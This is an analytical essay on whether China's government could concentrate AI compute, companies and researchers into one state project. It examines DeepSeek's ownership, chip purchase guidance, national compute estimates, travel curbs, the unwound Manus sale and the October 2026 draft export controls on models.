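The other state-backed investors include the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life. Each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The state's share of the money rose from 2% in June to about 27% in October, and was about 19% across both rounds.

Nearly all of that money came without voting rights. In June, private investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they could not sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed its shares sooner. The October investors went into a second partnership, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, and they have no votes either, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. A firm that is 99% owned by Liang now holds 0.0001% of that partnership but presumably manages it, because the managing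 partner in this kind of partnership makes the decisions however small its stake is. China Mobile invested as much as a large bank might, but it has no more say over DeepSeek's research than a bondholder would.

Unlike other investors, the national AI fund bought its DeepSeek shares directly in June, kept its votes and accepted no lock-up. CIW concludes that DeepSeek's business partners are in effect dealing with both Liang and Beijing, but this overstates Beijing's role if it is measured by votes. The fund paid roughly $150 million for less than 0.3% of the company, based on CIW's estimate that DeepSeek was worth $52–59 billion after the June round.

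Registry figures suggest that the fund invested directly again in October. 郑 reports that DeepSeek's registered capital grew by about 21.1%, so the new shares make up about 17.4% of the enlarged company. The October partnership owns 17.265%, so someone outside it must have received the remaining 0.16%. At the company's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth about 1 billion yuan, the amount the fund put in. The match could be a coincidence, since the figures are rounded and the stake could be worth anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 billion. If the fund did receive the stake, it now votes on roughly 0.4% of DeepSeek.

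State investors therefore supplied about 19% of the money in the two rounds, own about 5% of the company and probably hold less than 0.5% of the votes. That share is too small to block anything by itself, and nobody has reported that the fund holds special rights like those of a golden share. The fund could still have such rights, since companies rarely publish these terms.

How the fund ended up with so little is also disputed. It had at one stage planned to lead the June round, people familiar with the deal told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Liang may have refused to let it, or the fund may have had second thoughts about the price. The fund's total capital is about 60 billion yuan, so leading a round of 51 billion would have used much of it. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his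 own, equal to about a third of the fund's capital, so he had less need to accept anyone else's terms.

CIW says Liang Wenfeng raised money because rivals were hiring away DeepSeek's researchers. The company wasn't about to run out of cash. Luo Fuli, who had worked on the V3 model, left to lead AI at Xiaomi, and others went to ByteDance and Tencent for better pay. A company without a market value can't offer staff share options at a credible price, and the June round gave DeepSeek a market value. 东方财富网, citing people familiar with the matter, also attributes the October round to the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and a fear that the AI boom might end.

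The state-backed investors may also have had ordinary reasons to join. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that DeepSeek's valuation rose by more than half in four months, and that its October fundraising target rose from 50 billion to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion yuan as investors asked to take part. DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities, one of these investors, to prepare its share listing. Officials might have suggested that some of these enterprises invest, but no report says so, and a telecoms operator that sells cloud access to DeepSeek's models would have found the shares attractive without official encouragement.

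### An arm of the state, or a late discovery?

There is real evidence for the view that DeepSeek is an arm of the state. State enterprises now own part of it, a national fund is the only outside investor with voting rights, and provincial officials reportedly screen the investors who want to meet its managers. Some of its employees have reportedly given up their passports. It has adapted its models to Huawei's chips, which suits Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency. At least six of its October investors, including Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and the chipmaker SMIC, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

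Most of this dates from after R1. If DeepSeek were an arm of the state, it would normally have received state money at the beginning, when it was small and needed it. It would also be odd for ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi to poach a state project's researchers, or for a national fund to want to lead its first funding round and end up with 2%. Later evidence about ownership supports this view no better. As long as Liang controls the votes, investors can't force DeepSeek to make money sooner. He told investors before the June round that he would put basic research and artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit, and they invested anyway, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

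The opposite reading, that DeepSeek is a private laboratory the state discovered late, describes its first eighteen months well, although the premier had invited Liang before he was widely known outside China. Officials may also have helped DeepSeek before 2025 without leaving a public record. But Liang's chip purchases and his hedge fund's profits explain how the work was paid for, so there is no obvious funding gap for a hidden sponsor to fill.

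But the discovery story is incomplete for DeepSeek in late 2026, because the state has since gained ways to influence the company that don't depend on owning shares. Officials can find out who is talking to DeepSeek by screening its investors, and they can stop people from leaving by holding their passports. Both are far from directing its research. The best example of steering would be the move to Huawei chips, but DeepSeek also had a commercial reason for that, because American export controls limited what else it could buy. Nothing public shows officials choosing what DeepSeek trains, and there is no sign of them merging it with other developers. Its reported investors include Tencent, which has its own AI models and gets no votes, but not Alibaba or ByteDance.

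The other leading developers have taken different paths from DeepSeek's. Tencent is a listed company that competes with DeepSeek while owning part of it, and ByteDance has a state-appointed director on the board of its main Chinese unit. Moonshot grew on ordinary venture capital, while Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University and took money from city governments early on. A government that wanted to combine these companies would face founders with very different obligations to the state.

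DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, where Ant had also planned to list. A listing would let DeepSeek's investors sell their shares, but the company would have to go through the same securities regulator that approved Ant's share sale and the same exchange that then suspended it. Liang has arranged for outsiders to have almost no votes, but the timing of the listing will depend on officials he doesn't control.

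## Can Beijing direct chips and money to a single project?

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek's votes, but he still has to get chips, and officials have several ways to influence who gets them. The takeover in AI 2027 depends on that influence. In the scenario, one collective uses almost half of China's compute by mid-2026, and a single site holds 40% of it by February 2027. To concentrate compute this way, officials would have to know who has the country's chips, redirect new ones and take some existing ones from their current users.

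### What officials told companies to buy

Beijing has mostly told companies what not to buy. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American export controls. Washington stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from buying it, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged purchases for government and national security work, but they did not ban the chip. In some, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed them and whether they had found security problems. A company that answered would have told the state more about its hardware than the CAC's filing system now requires.

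Officials issued the notices because they suspected that Nvidia's chips could report their location or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denies, and because they wanted Chinese chipmakers to have customers. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, thought Beijing was using uncertainty to reserve enough of the market for Huawei to sell every chip it could make, while companies bought H20s for the rest. Such a strategy would require much less force than a ban.

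In September 2025 the CAC went further and told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Engadget adds that the companies then reportedly told their suppliers to stop all work on it. The CAC published no rule, but the companies seem to have obeyed this informal guidance.

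The companies may have given up little by obeying. Bloomberg's sources said several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. But according to a later Reuters article in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, the big technology companies had initially shown little interest because they found the chip expensive and hoped Washington would allow a better one.

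Officials then ordered new data centres that had received any state funds to use only Chinese AI chips, two people told Reuters (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel their purchases. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case, according to TechInformed, which also cites a Reuters count of more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data-centre projects since 2021. The order therefore covered a lot of construction, but it did not apply to data centres that Alibaba or ByteDance built without state money.

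The best evidence that Beijing can keep chips from private companies is its handling of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip that Washington later allowed into China under licence. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. He cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by about spring 2026. American licensing conditions may explain part of the lack of sales, but Graylin concludes that Beijing was slowing its own laboratories.

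Beijing had begun to relax by the autumn. The industry ministry (MIIT) asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many RTX PRO 5500 chips they planned to buy, and told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases. The Business Times' *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* attributes this account to The Information, and Reuters could not verify it. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each. Nvidia warned its partners that they might receive only 5–10% of the cards they had requested.

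The RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well as the chip whose orders the CAC told companies to cancel a year earlier. Officials apparently changed their minds because companies were short of compute, although nobody has published their reasoning. Through the approval process, officials learned what the companies planned to buy, and they could have refused. They have not told ByteDance to give its cards to Alibaba, or told either company to send its cards to a shared site.

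### Training abroad

Chinese companies could still use better chips outside China. After a Shanghai conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. American law kept those chips out of China, but until recently it did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in Malaysia.

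Beijing's purchase guidance didn't affect this arrangement, and no public order from Beijing has told companies to move the work back to China. Officials could issue one because the companies' managers and owners are in China, but officials could not move the foreign-owned chips.

Washington has more power over this compute than Beijing does. Early in November 2026, Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026). Since 19 November, an American rule has required covered overseas data centres to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with significant computing capacity on advanced American chips. Chip sellers then told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to drop Chinese customers, according to Singh's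 *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. It's too early to tell how much capacity Chinese companies will lose.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to its R1 model. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running the finished model to answer users). The failures helped delay the new model.

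Officials got DeepSeek to try Huawei chips, which it would probably not have chosen, and had to accept its decision to abandon the attempt when the hardware failed. If DeepSeek was the project Beijing most wanted to succeed, insisting on Huawei chips would have harmed it. In AI 2027, the stolen Agent-2 model solves a similar problem with mixed hardware in about a month, whereas DeepSeek had only its own engineers and Huawei's to work on the problem.

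DeepSeek adapted the software for V4, its 2026 model, to run on Huawei's chips. Graylin describes a government push for some leading laboratories to optimise their models for Chinese chips before release, and names DeepSeek and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, among the developers doing such work. He adds that developers have already trained some Chinese models on Chinese chips, but he doesn't name the models. Adapting a finished model is easier than training one, because a training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run.

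Besides the shortage of Nvidia chips, DeepSeek had another commercial reason to cooperate, because it expects to sell its models to Chinese customers who own Huawei chips. The state may have had more influence on when DeepSeek did the work than on whether it did.

### What the switch to Chinese chips cost

Beijing has had more success with the market as a whole. Chinese makers supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to IDC figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had 55%, down from the 95% it claimed before American sanctions. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips. In 2024 it had reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI.

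American export controls explain much of the drop in Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips. They removed Nvidia's best chips from the Chinese market, and the H20 ban of April 2025 removed the substitute for several months. Beijing's own effect is clearest later, when the US allowed exports of the H20 and H200 but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them or withheld approval. Otherwise, Alibaba and Tencent would probably have bought many more.

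The change hurt companies in several ways. Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies. In a survey of 60 Chinese executives that Fortune (2026) reported in July, 80% said their infrastructure spending was over budget, mostly because of AI projects. Engineers who might have improved models spent their time making them work on unfamiliar hardware. People at the Shanghai conference repeatedly told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best.

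These costs may be falling. Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 produce 50–150% more text per second than the H20, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. But the H20 is a weak chip to compare them with, and the RTX PRO 5500 orders show that Chinese companies will still spend billions of dollars on a modest Nvidia chip when officials let them.

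### How much compute China has

Two articles in the newsletter ChinaTalk give the most detailed public estimates. In one, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counted chips by source and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is close to the 3 million that AI 2027 gives China in mid-2026, although Zakaria's count runs only to about the end of 2025.

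| Source | H100-equivalents | Share | What Beijing would have to do to collect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | It cannot move the chips, only direct the tenants |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% | Take them from buyers, or redirect new output |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% | Take them from known buyers |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 16% | Find them first |

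The first and last rows are the least certain, because Zakaria had to simulate them from scattered reports. He raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of one news story about a $2.6 billion smuggling plot. The largest unknown in the rented total is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, although Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data so far. A company can avoid that delay by keeping the whole run inside one foreign data centre, and Graylin found that developers do train abroad.

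A day later Nick Corvino published a second estimate in ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which starts from how much compute China's AI services need. He calculated that serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running nonstop. He assumed that installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the figure to 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training brought the total to about 558,000. He then divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's chips working at any moment, and got 2.8 million.

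The two articles agree almost exactly, but the second is weak support for the first. Corvino's 558,000 already allows for idle time, so dividing it by 20% allows for idle time twice. Dividing only the chips actually at work, about 270,000 with training averaged over the year, by the same 20% gives roughly 1.4 million, which is below the bottom of Zakaria's range. Corvino also warns that changing the 20% to 10% would double his answer.

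A speech on the website of the National Data Administration, a government agency, puts China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop, a thousand trillion calculations a second, at the 16-bit precision common in training. If officials used that measure, they counted about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If they used 8-bit precision, as Zakaria does, their figure equals only half as many H100s. Either way, the government has a national total, which it would need before it could plan an allocation.

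### Who holds it

Public estimates of the total don't break it down by owner. Epoch AI puts all mainland Chinese buyers in one category and leaves dividing them up for later work. Other evidence gives only a rough idea of who owns what.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for about half of the more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500 cards that Chinese customers have ordered, or about a sixth each on average. In Dean's figures for late 2024, the four largest technology companies together owned about 64% of the compute China used, an average of 16% each. ByteDance is probably above both averages. It had 37.5% of the market for selling access to models in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025), but that market was worth only about $184 million, so ByteDance's share of it is weak evidence of who owns the most chips.

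Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are buying chips to compete with one another, and each has customers who depend on it. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion a year earlier, and Tencent announced a nearly threefold increase in its investment, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

State-owned operators, including the telecoms companies and provincially subsidised data centres, hold some of the remaining chips. The evidence does not show exactly how many, but no estimate puts any of these operators near the holdings of the three large private companies.

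American compute is also spread out. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). With Meta's and SpaceXAI's laboratories, the five leading developers used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's 20 million. OpenAI, the largest of the five, had less than 9% of the world total. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The Chinese project in AI 2027 therefore takes a far larger share of its country's chips than any American developer has taken.

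A project with that share would still have a fairly ordinary amount of compute for a frontier developer. Half of Zakaria's total is 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

### The national fund, vouchers and AI Plus

The state's AI money is smaller and more scattered than the large announcements suggest. The national AI industry fund, which bought the small voting stake in DeepSeek, was set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Alibaba invested twice that in a single year. The fund can buy influence in start-ups that need cash, but it could not pay for a site like the CDZ. The CDZ's 2 million H100-equivalents would cost more than twice the fund's capital even at $10,000 each.

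Public bodies of many kinds have put $100 billion into data centres since 2021, and state banks could lend more. Directing that money to a single project would be harder, because much of it belongs to provinces and cities that want the resulting jobs and taxes for themselves. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are held accountable for employment, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor who sent his city's chips to another province would do worse on at least the first three.

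Cities offer developers office space, some computing capacity and access to local leaders. People in the industry often told Graylin that this access was the most valuable part. Many cities also issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for rented computing. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025. A voucher can bring a start-up to a particular city or data centre, but the start-up still decides what to train. Central and local governments have also asked start-ups for shares. Companies that hope to sell abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a partly state-owned company.

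In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through six areas, from scientific research to public administration. The plan set targets of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) compares it with Internet Plus, an earlier plan for online services. In both, the central government announces its goals, local governments and private investors supply the money, and many projects fail while a few succeed.

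Singer expected AI Plus to fall short because venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped by nearly 50% in early 2025, local governments were deep in debt, and fitting AI to a hospital's procedures takes years of development work. DeepSeek's two rounds in 2026 show that money has since returned for the leading developers. His concern about hospitals and factories remains, since they interest investors much less.

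AI Plus also works against concentrating chips in a single project. Corvino estimates that inference uses more than three times as many chips as training. On his figures, pooling every dedicated training cluster in China would produce only about 128,000 H100-equivalents, so a project with half the national total would have to take most of its chips from chatbots, shopping sites and the businesses that AI Plus tells to adopt AI. Beijing could decide that the race mattered more, but it would be abandoning targets that its ministries and provinces are working towards.

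China's leaders have complained about how the provinces follow such signals. In July 2025 Xi asked a conference on cities whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The following month an official at the planning commission (NDRC) promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI. These warnings suggest that the centre dislikes provinces building the same things. They also show that its own enthusiasm had encouraged this duplication, and that it had not yet stopped it.

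### Wuhan's state-led project

The state has organized its own AI projects. In Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the city's East Lake High-Tech Development Zone founded a research institute. Its best-known work is Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and sound and runs on Huawei's chips. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, have described Wuhan's AI effort as an alternative route to general intelligence that relies less on ever larger language models and more on using AI in the city's industries and public life.

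The Wuhan project is the nearest real counterpart to the CDZ, because a state academy, a chip company and a local government work together in one place towards a goal that officials support. But the partners already belonged to the state or had reasons to join. Huawei gained a customer for its chips, the zone gained a prestigious institute, and no private laboratory had to give up staff or hardware. The institute has not become a leading developer. Officials can evidently start such a project, but Wuhan does not show that they could move Alibaba's or ByteDance's chips into one.

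### What 40% would take

On Zakaria's figures, 40% of China's compute is about 1.14 million H100-equivalents, and only about 1.8 million of China's total are inside the country. A single Chinese site with that 40% would therefore need 63% of the AI compute in China, or 83% of the compute that was not smuggled if officials could not find the smuggled chips. Either share would leave little for the companies that own the chips now.

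The collective that uses almost half of national compute in mid-2026 is a little easier to imagine, because its members would not have to move anything. ByteDance, for example, could run part of a joint project in Johor. But competitors would have to cooperate, and Beijing would have to trust its most important project to data centres that Washington can close.

Officials would find it easier to redirect new chips than ones already delivered. Morgan Stanley projects that Huawei will have 62% of the Chinese market for domestic AI chips in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, one manufacturer, SMIC, has made all of the domestic AI chips produced in high volume, including Huawei's and Cambricon's. An official who could decide which orders SMIC filled and where Huawei delivered would control most of the domestic supply without confronting any AI company, because buyers would just wait longer for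 their chips.

Even so, it would be slow. Huawei's 812,000 chips of 2025 were worth between 270,000 and 620,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how many were the stronger 910C. At that rate, Huawei's whole output would take between two and four years to reach 1.14 million H100-equivalents. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% in 2026, and if production grew as fast, the job would still take more than a year. AI 2027 allows about eight months. A sudden jump in production is unlikely because SMIC gets a low share of working chips from each batch.

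The American rule of November 2026 could put a larger share of China's compute within Beijing's reach. If Chinese companies lost all the capacity they rent abroad, the national total would fall to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and 40% of it would be only 730,000. Companies that had lost their best training hardware might also be more willing to share what was left. The resulting project would be smaller than the one in AI 2027 and would depend much more on the Huawei chips that DeepSeek could not get to work for training in 2025.

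## Can Beijing keep models, companies and researchers in the country?

The takeover in AI 2027 works only if the researchers, companies and models Beijing wants to combine are still in China at the time. In 2026, Beijing tightened its limits on their leaving the country more than any other control. Officials have restricted researchers' travel, undone the sale of a start-up to Meta and proposed licences for exporting advanced models.

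### Researchers

Most of what outsiders know about the travel limits comes from unnamed sources. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was urgent. The guidance was informal and did not ban travel, but those who went were supposed to tell officials beforehand and brief them afterwards. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that Washington would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018.

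The limits on DeepSeek's staff seem firmer, but it is less clear who imposed them. The Information reported in March 2025 that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was holding some research employees' passports. State enterprises and government offices have long done this with senior staff, but it is unusual in a private company. Officials may have told High-Flyer to do it, or its managers may have guessed what officials wanted. High-Flyer also had its own reasons to keep researchers away from foreign recruiters.

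By July 2026, China had apparently expanded the travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms, according to a report linked in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials do not appear to have published a rule that lists the jobs or companies covered, so a researcher may learn of the limit only when asking to travel.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had summoned two founders of Manus, its chief executive and chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. The start-up had moved to Singapore, and Beijing was reviewing its sale at the time.

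Travel limits keep researchers in China, but holding passports would not have stopped DeepSeek's researchers from leaving for its Chinese rivals. The limits do reduce researchers' bargaining power with the state. If officials wanted to move a researcher to a guarded site, the researcher could still refuse or work badly, but could not take a job in California instead. Chinese researchers working abroad may also hesitate to return if they think they won't be able to leave again, though nobody seems to have measured this.

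### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its founders started in China and moved the company to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April the planning commission (NDRC) ordered Meta to unwind the deal.

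The NDRC acted under its power to review foreign investment, not under export law, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. Rules issued in December 2020 let an office at the NDRC prohibit an investment on national security grounds. If the parties have already completed a prohibited investment, they must dispose of the shares or assets and return to the situation before the deal. The rules cover both direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and the inclusion of indirect investment is probably why they applied to a Singapore-based company's sale to a California-based one.

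Manus remained within Beijing's reach after moving to Singapore, partly because its founders were Chinese citizens who went to Beijing when officials called them. Beijing also had leverage over the buyer, Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A start-up with foreign founders, no Chinese staff and a buyer that does no business in China would be harder to stop, but few start-ups that leave China fit that description, at least in their first years.

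Beijing's power over Manus was limited to stopping its sale to Meta. An order to unwind a purchase returns the company to its former owners but doesn't control what they build or whom they work with. Beijing's order also came about four months after the deal, by which time Meta's engineers could have learned a good deal about how the product worked.

Officials seem to have been unsure which law applied to such cases. During 2026 they also investigated Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad for possible breaches of export control law, according to Reuters' sources. In early June the authorities issued new rules tightening control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. By then MOFCOM was preparing to put AI on its list of controlled technologies.

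### The talks in the summer

Reuters reported on 8 July that MOFCOM had led meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. NDRC officials also attended. Three people familiar with the meetings said participants discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits could apply to both closed and more open models, and that officials had not settled the scope. The limits might cover only future models.

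Officials also discussed two harsher ideas, according to a single source for each, apparently the same person: making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Two of Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China's interests. In June, Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government eased the order.

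Chinese legal experts had proposed a more graduated system in May, in a discussion summarised by a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones would undergo security reviews. Developers would keep the most sensitive frontier models off the public internet or inside China. Adopting the proposal would have ended China's practice of giving away its best models.

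### What the October draft covers

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and the other 17 restricted, meaning exporters would need a licence. The catalogue is older than the Export Control Law. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and a regulation on technology trade, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

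The six prohibited entries include software that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical systems, high-performance agents for use in defence or core government systems, and any model offered as a service after training on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. The restricted entries include designs for advanced AI chips, methods of linking more than 10,000 AI chips into a cluster, and translation software for China's minority languages.

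For frontier developers, the most important entry restricts the "core technology" of large models. This means the weights and also key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs and techniques for faster training and inference. A model falls under the entry if it passes any one of three tests:

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
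| Computing used in training | At least 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Four: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| Ranking | World top ten on performance, use, safety, training efficiency or other measures | Unclear, possibly many |

ChinaTalk took the counts in the first two rows from Epoch AI's data. The computing threshold, also used in American rules such as a 2023 order by President Biden, would currently cover no developer in China. The size test suits Chinese developers better because many of them build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task, which reduces the number of training operations. No DeepSeek model had reached 2 trillion parameters, but the company's next one might. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

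The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and leaderboards often disagree, so a company could meet the test by placing in the top ten for one narrow skill. A developer could keep its next model just under 2 trillion parameters to avoid the rule, but it would be unlikely to give up a place in the world's top ten.

A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, points out that sending the weights abroad is enough to trigger the restriction, even if the data never leaves China. The entry exempts data that anyone can lawfully obtain. It also exempts models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training set, if the company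 meets conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing that data.

### The same model, by API and on a customer's servers

Suppose a bank in Malaysia wants to use a Hangzhou developer's closed model, which has 2.5 trillion parameters. The ministry says its test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Under the draft and the ministry's answers to reporters, as reported by Xinhua, the bank's options would therefore get quite different treatment.

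| How the bank gets the model | What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It sends questions through an API (a programming interface) or a website to servers in China | Answers only | Not controlled |
| The developer installs the model on the bank's servers | The weights | Licence needed |
| The developer runs it in its own data centre abroad | The weights, though the developer keeps them | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
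| The bank's staff use a lightweight version on their phones | A much smaller model | Not controlled, though "lightweight" is undefined |
| The developer publishes the weights and the bank downloads them | The weights, to everyone | Automatic licence, and no control once they are public |

With the API, the bank can use the model only while the developer allows it. If the model is on the bank's own servers, the bank can keep running it whatever the developer or Beijing later decides, and an engineer there could copy or modify it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that giving a foreign customer the ability to run the model is an export of technology, even if the developer keeps all the intellectual property in the contract.

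Under these rules, the developer needs an ordinary licence to give the weights to one bank but qualifies for an automatic one if it publishes them. If MOFCOM refused the ordinary licence, the developer could publish the weights and the bank could download them. The rules make little sense as a way of keeping dangerous models in China, but more sense if the ministry wants Chinese open models to keep spreading and mainly objects to private transfers of technology that foreigners could not otherwise get. Publishing weights also reveals only part of the technology, because developers usually keep the training code and data private.

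The ministry's test is hard to apply when Chinese companies train their best models in rented data centres abroad, as they often do. The finished weights are created abroad, so they never leave China. But the companies would still have to send the code and model design from China to the data centre, and both count as core technology. The ministry has promised easier licensing for data centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, and for joint research that uses foreign resources, but it has not mentioned chips rented from a foreign cloud company.

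Enforcement will depend heavily on the companies. The ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. At one byte per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Officials would notice if Alibaba sold a model to a foreign bank, because such deals involve contracts, invoices and foreign payments. They would be much less likely to notice an engineer sharing training code with colleagues in a Singapore office.

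### Registration in six days

The licences are only a proposal, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Since 16 October exporters have had to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the 40 technologies, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. They must register when they sell a technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take over the technology or its Chinese owner. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice.

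The rule on takeovers would cover some deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, but only if the technology is in China and on the list. To be covered, an agent start-up would also have to meet the draft's performance thresholds. ChinaTalk therefore slightly overstates the rule's reach when it says that it "effectively codifies the Manus case", so that moving abroad would no longer let a company escape. For now the rule requires only registration, but officials would hear about a sale before it happened, whereas with Manus they intervened after the companies had signed.

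According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration. The form covers the technology's recipient, intended use and level of secrecy. It also covers exports made without a contract, a category that may be meant to capture open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. MOFCOM will therefore know much more about who is buying Chinese AI by the time it settles the final list.

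On 22 October Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The post, as quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, adds that the companies had gone on to publish models and license them for use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, which is stronger than the Chinese wording. The post doesn't name the models or explain why the companies registered. DeepSeek's models were below the size threshold, so it probably registered because of the ranking test or to be safe.

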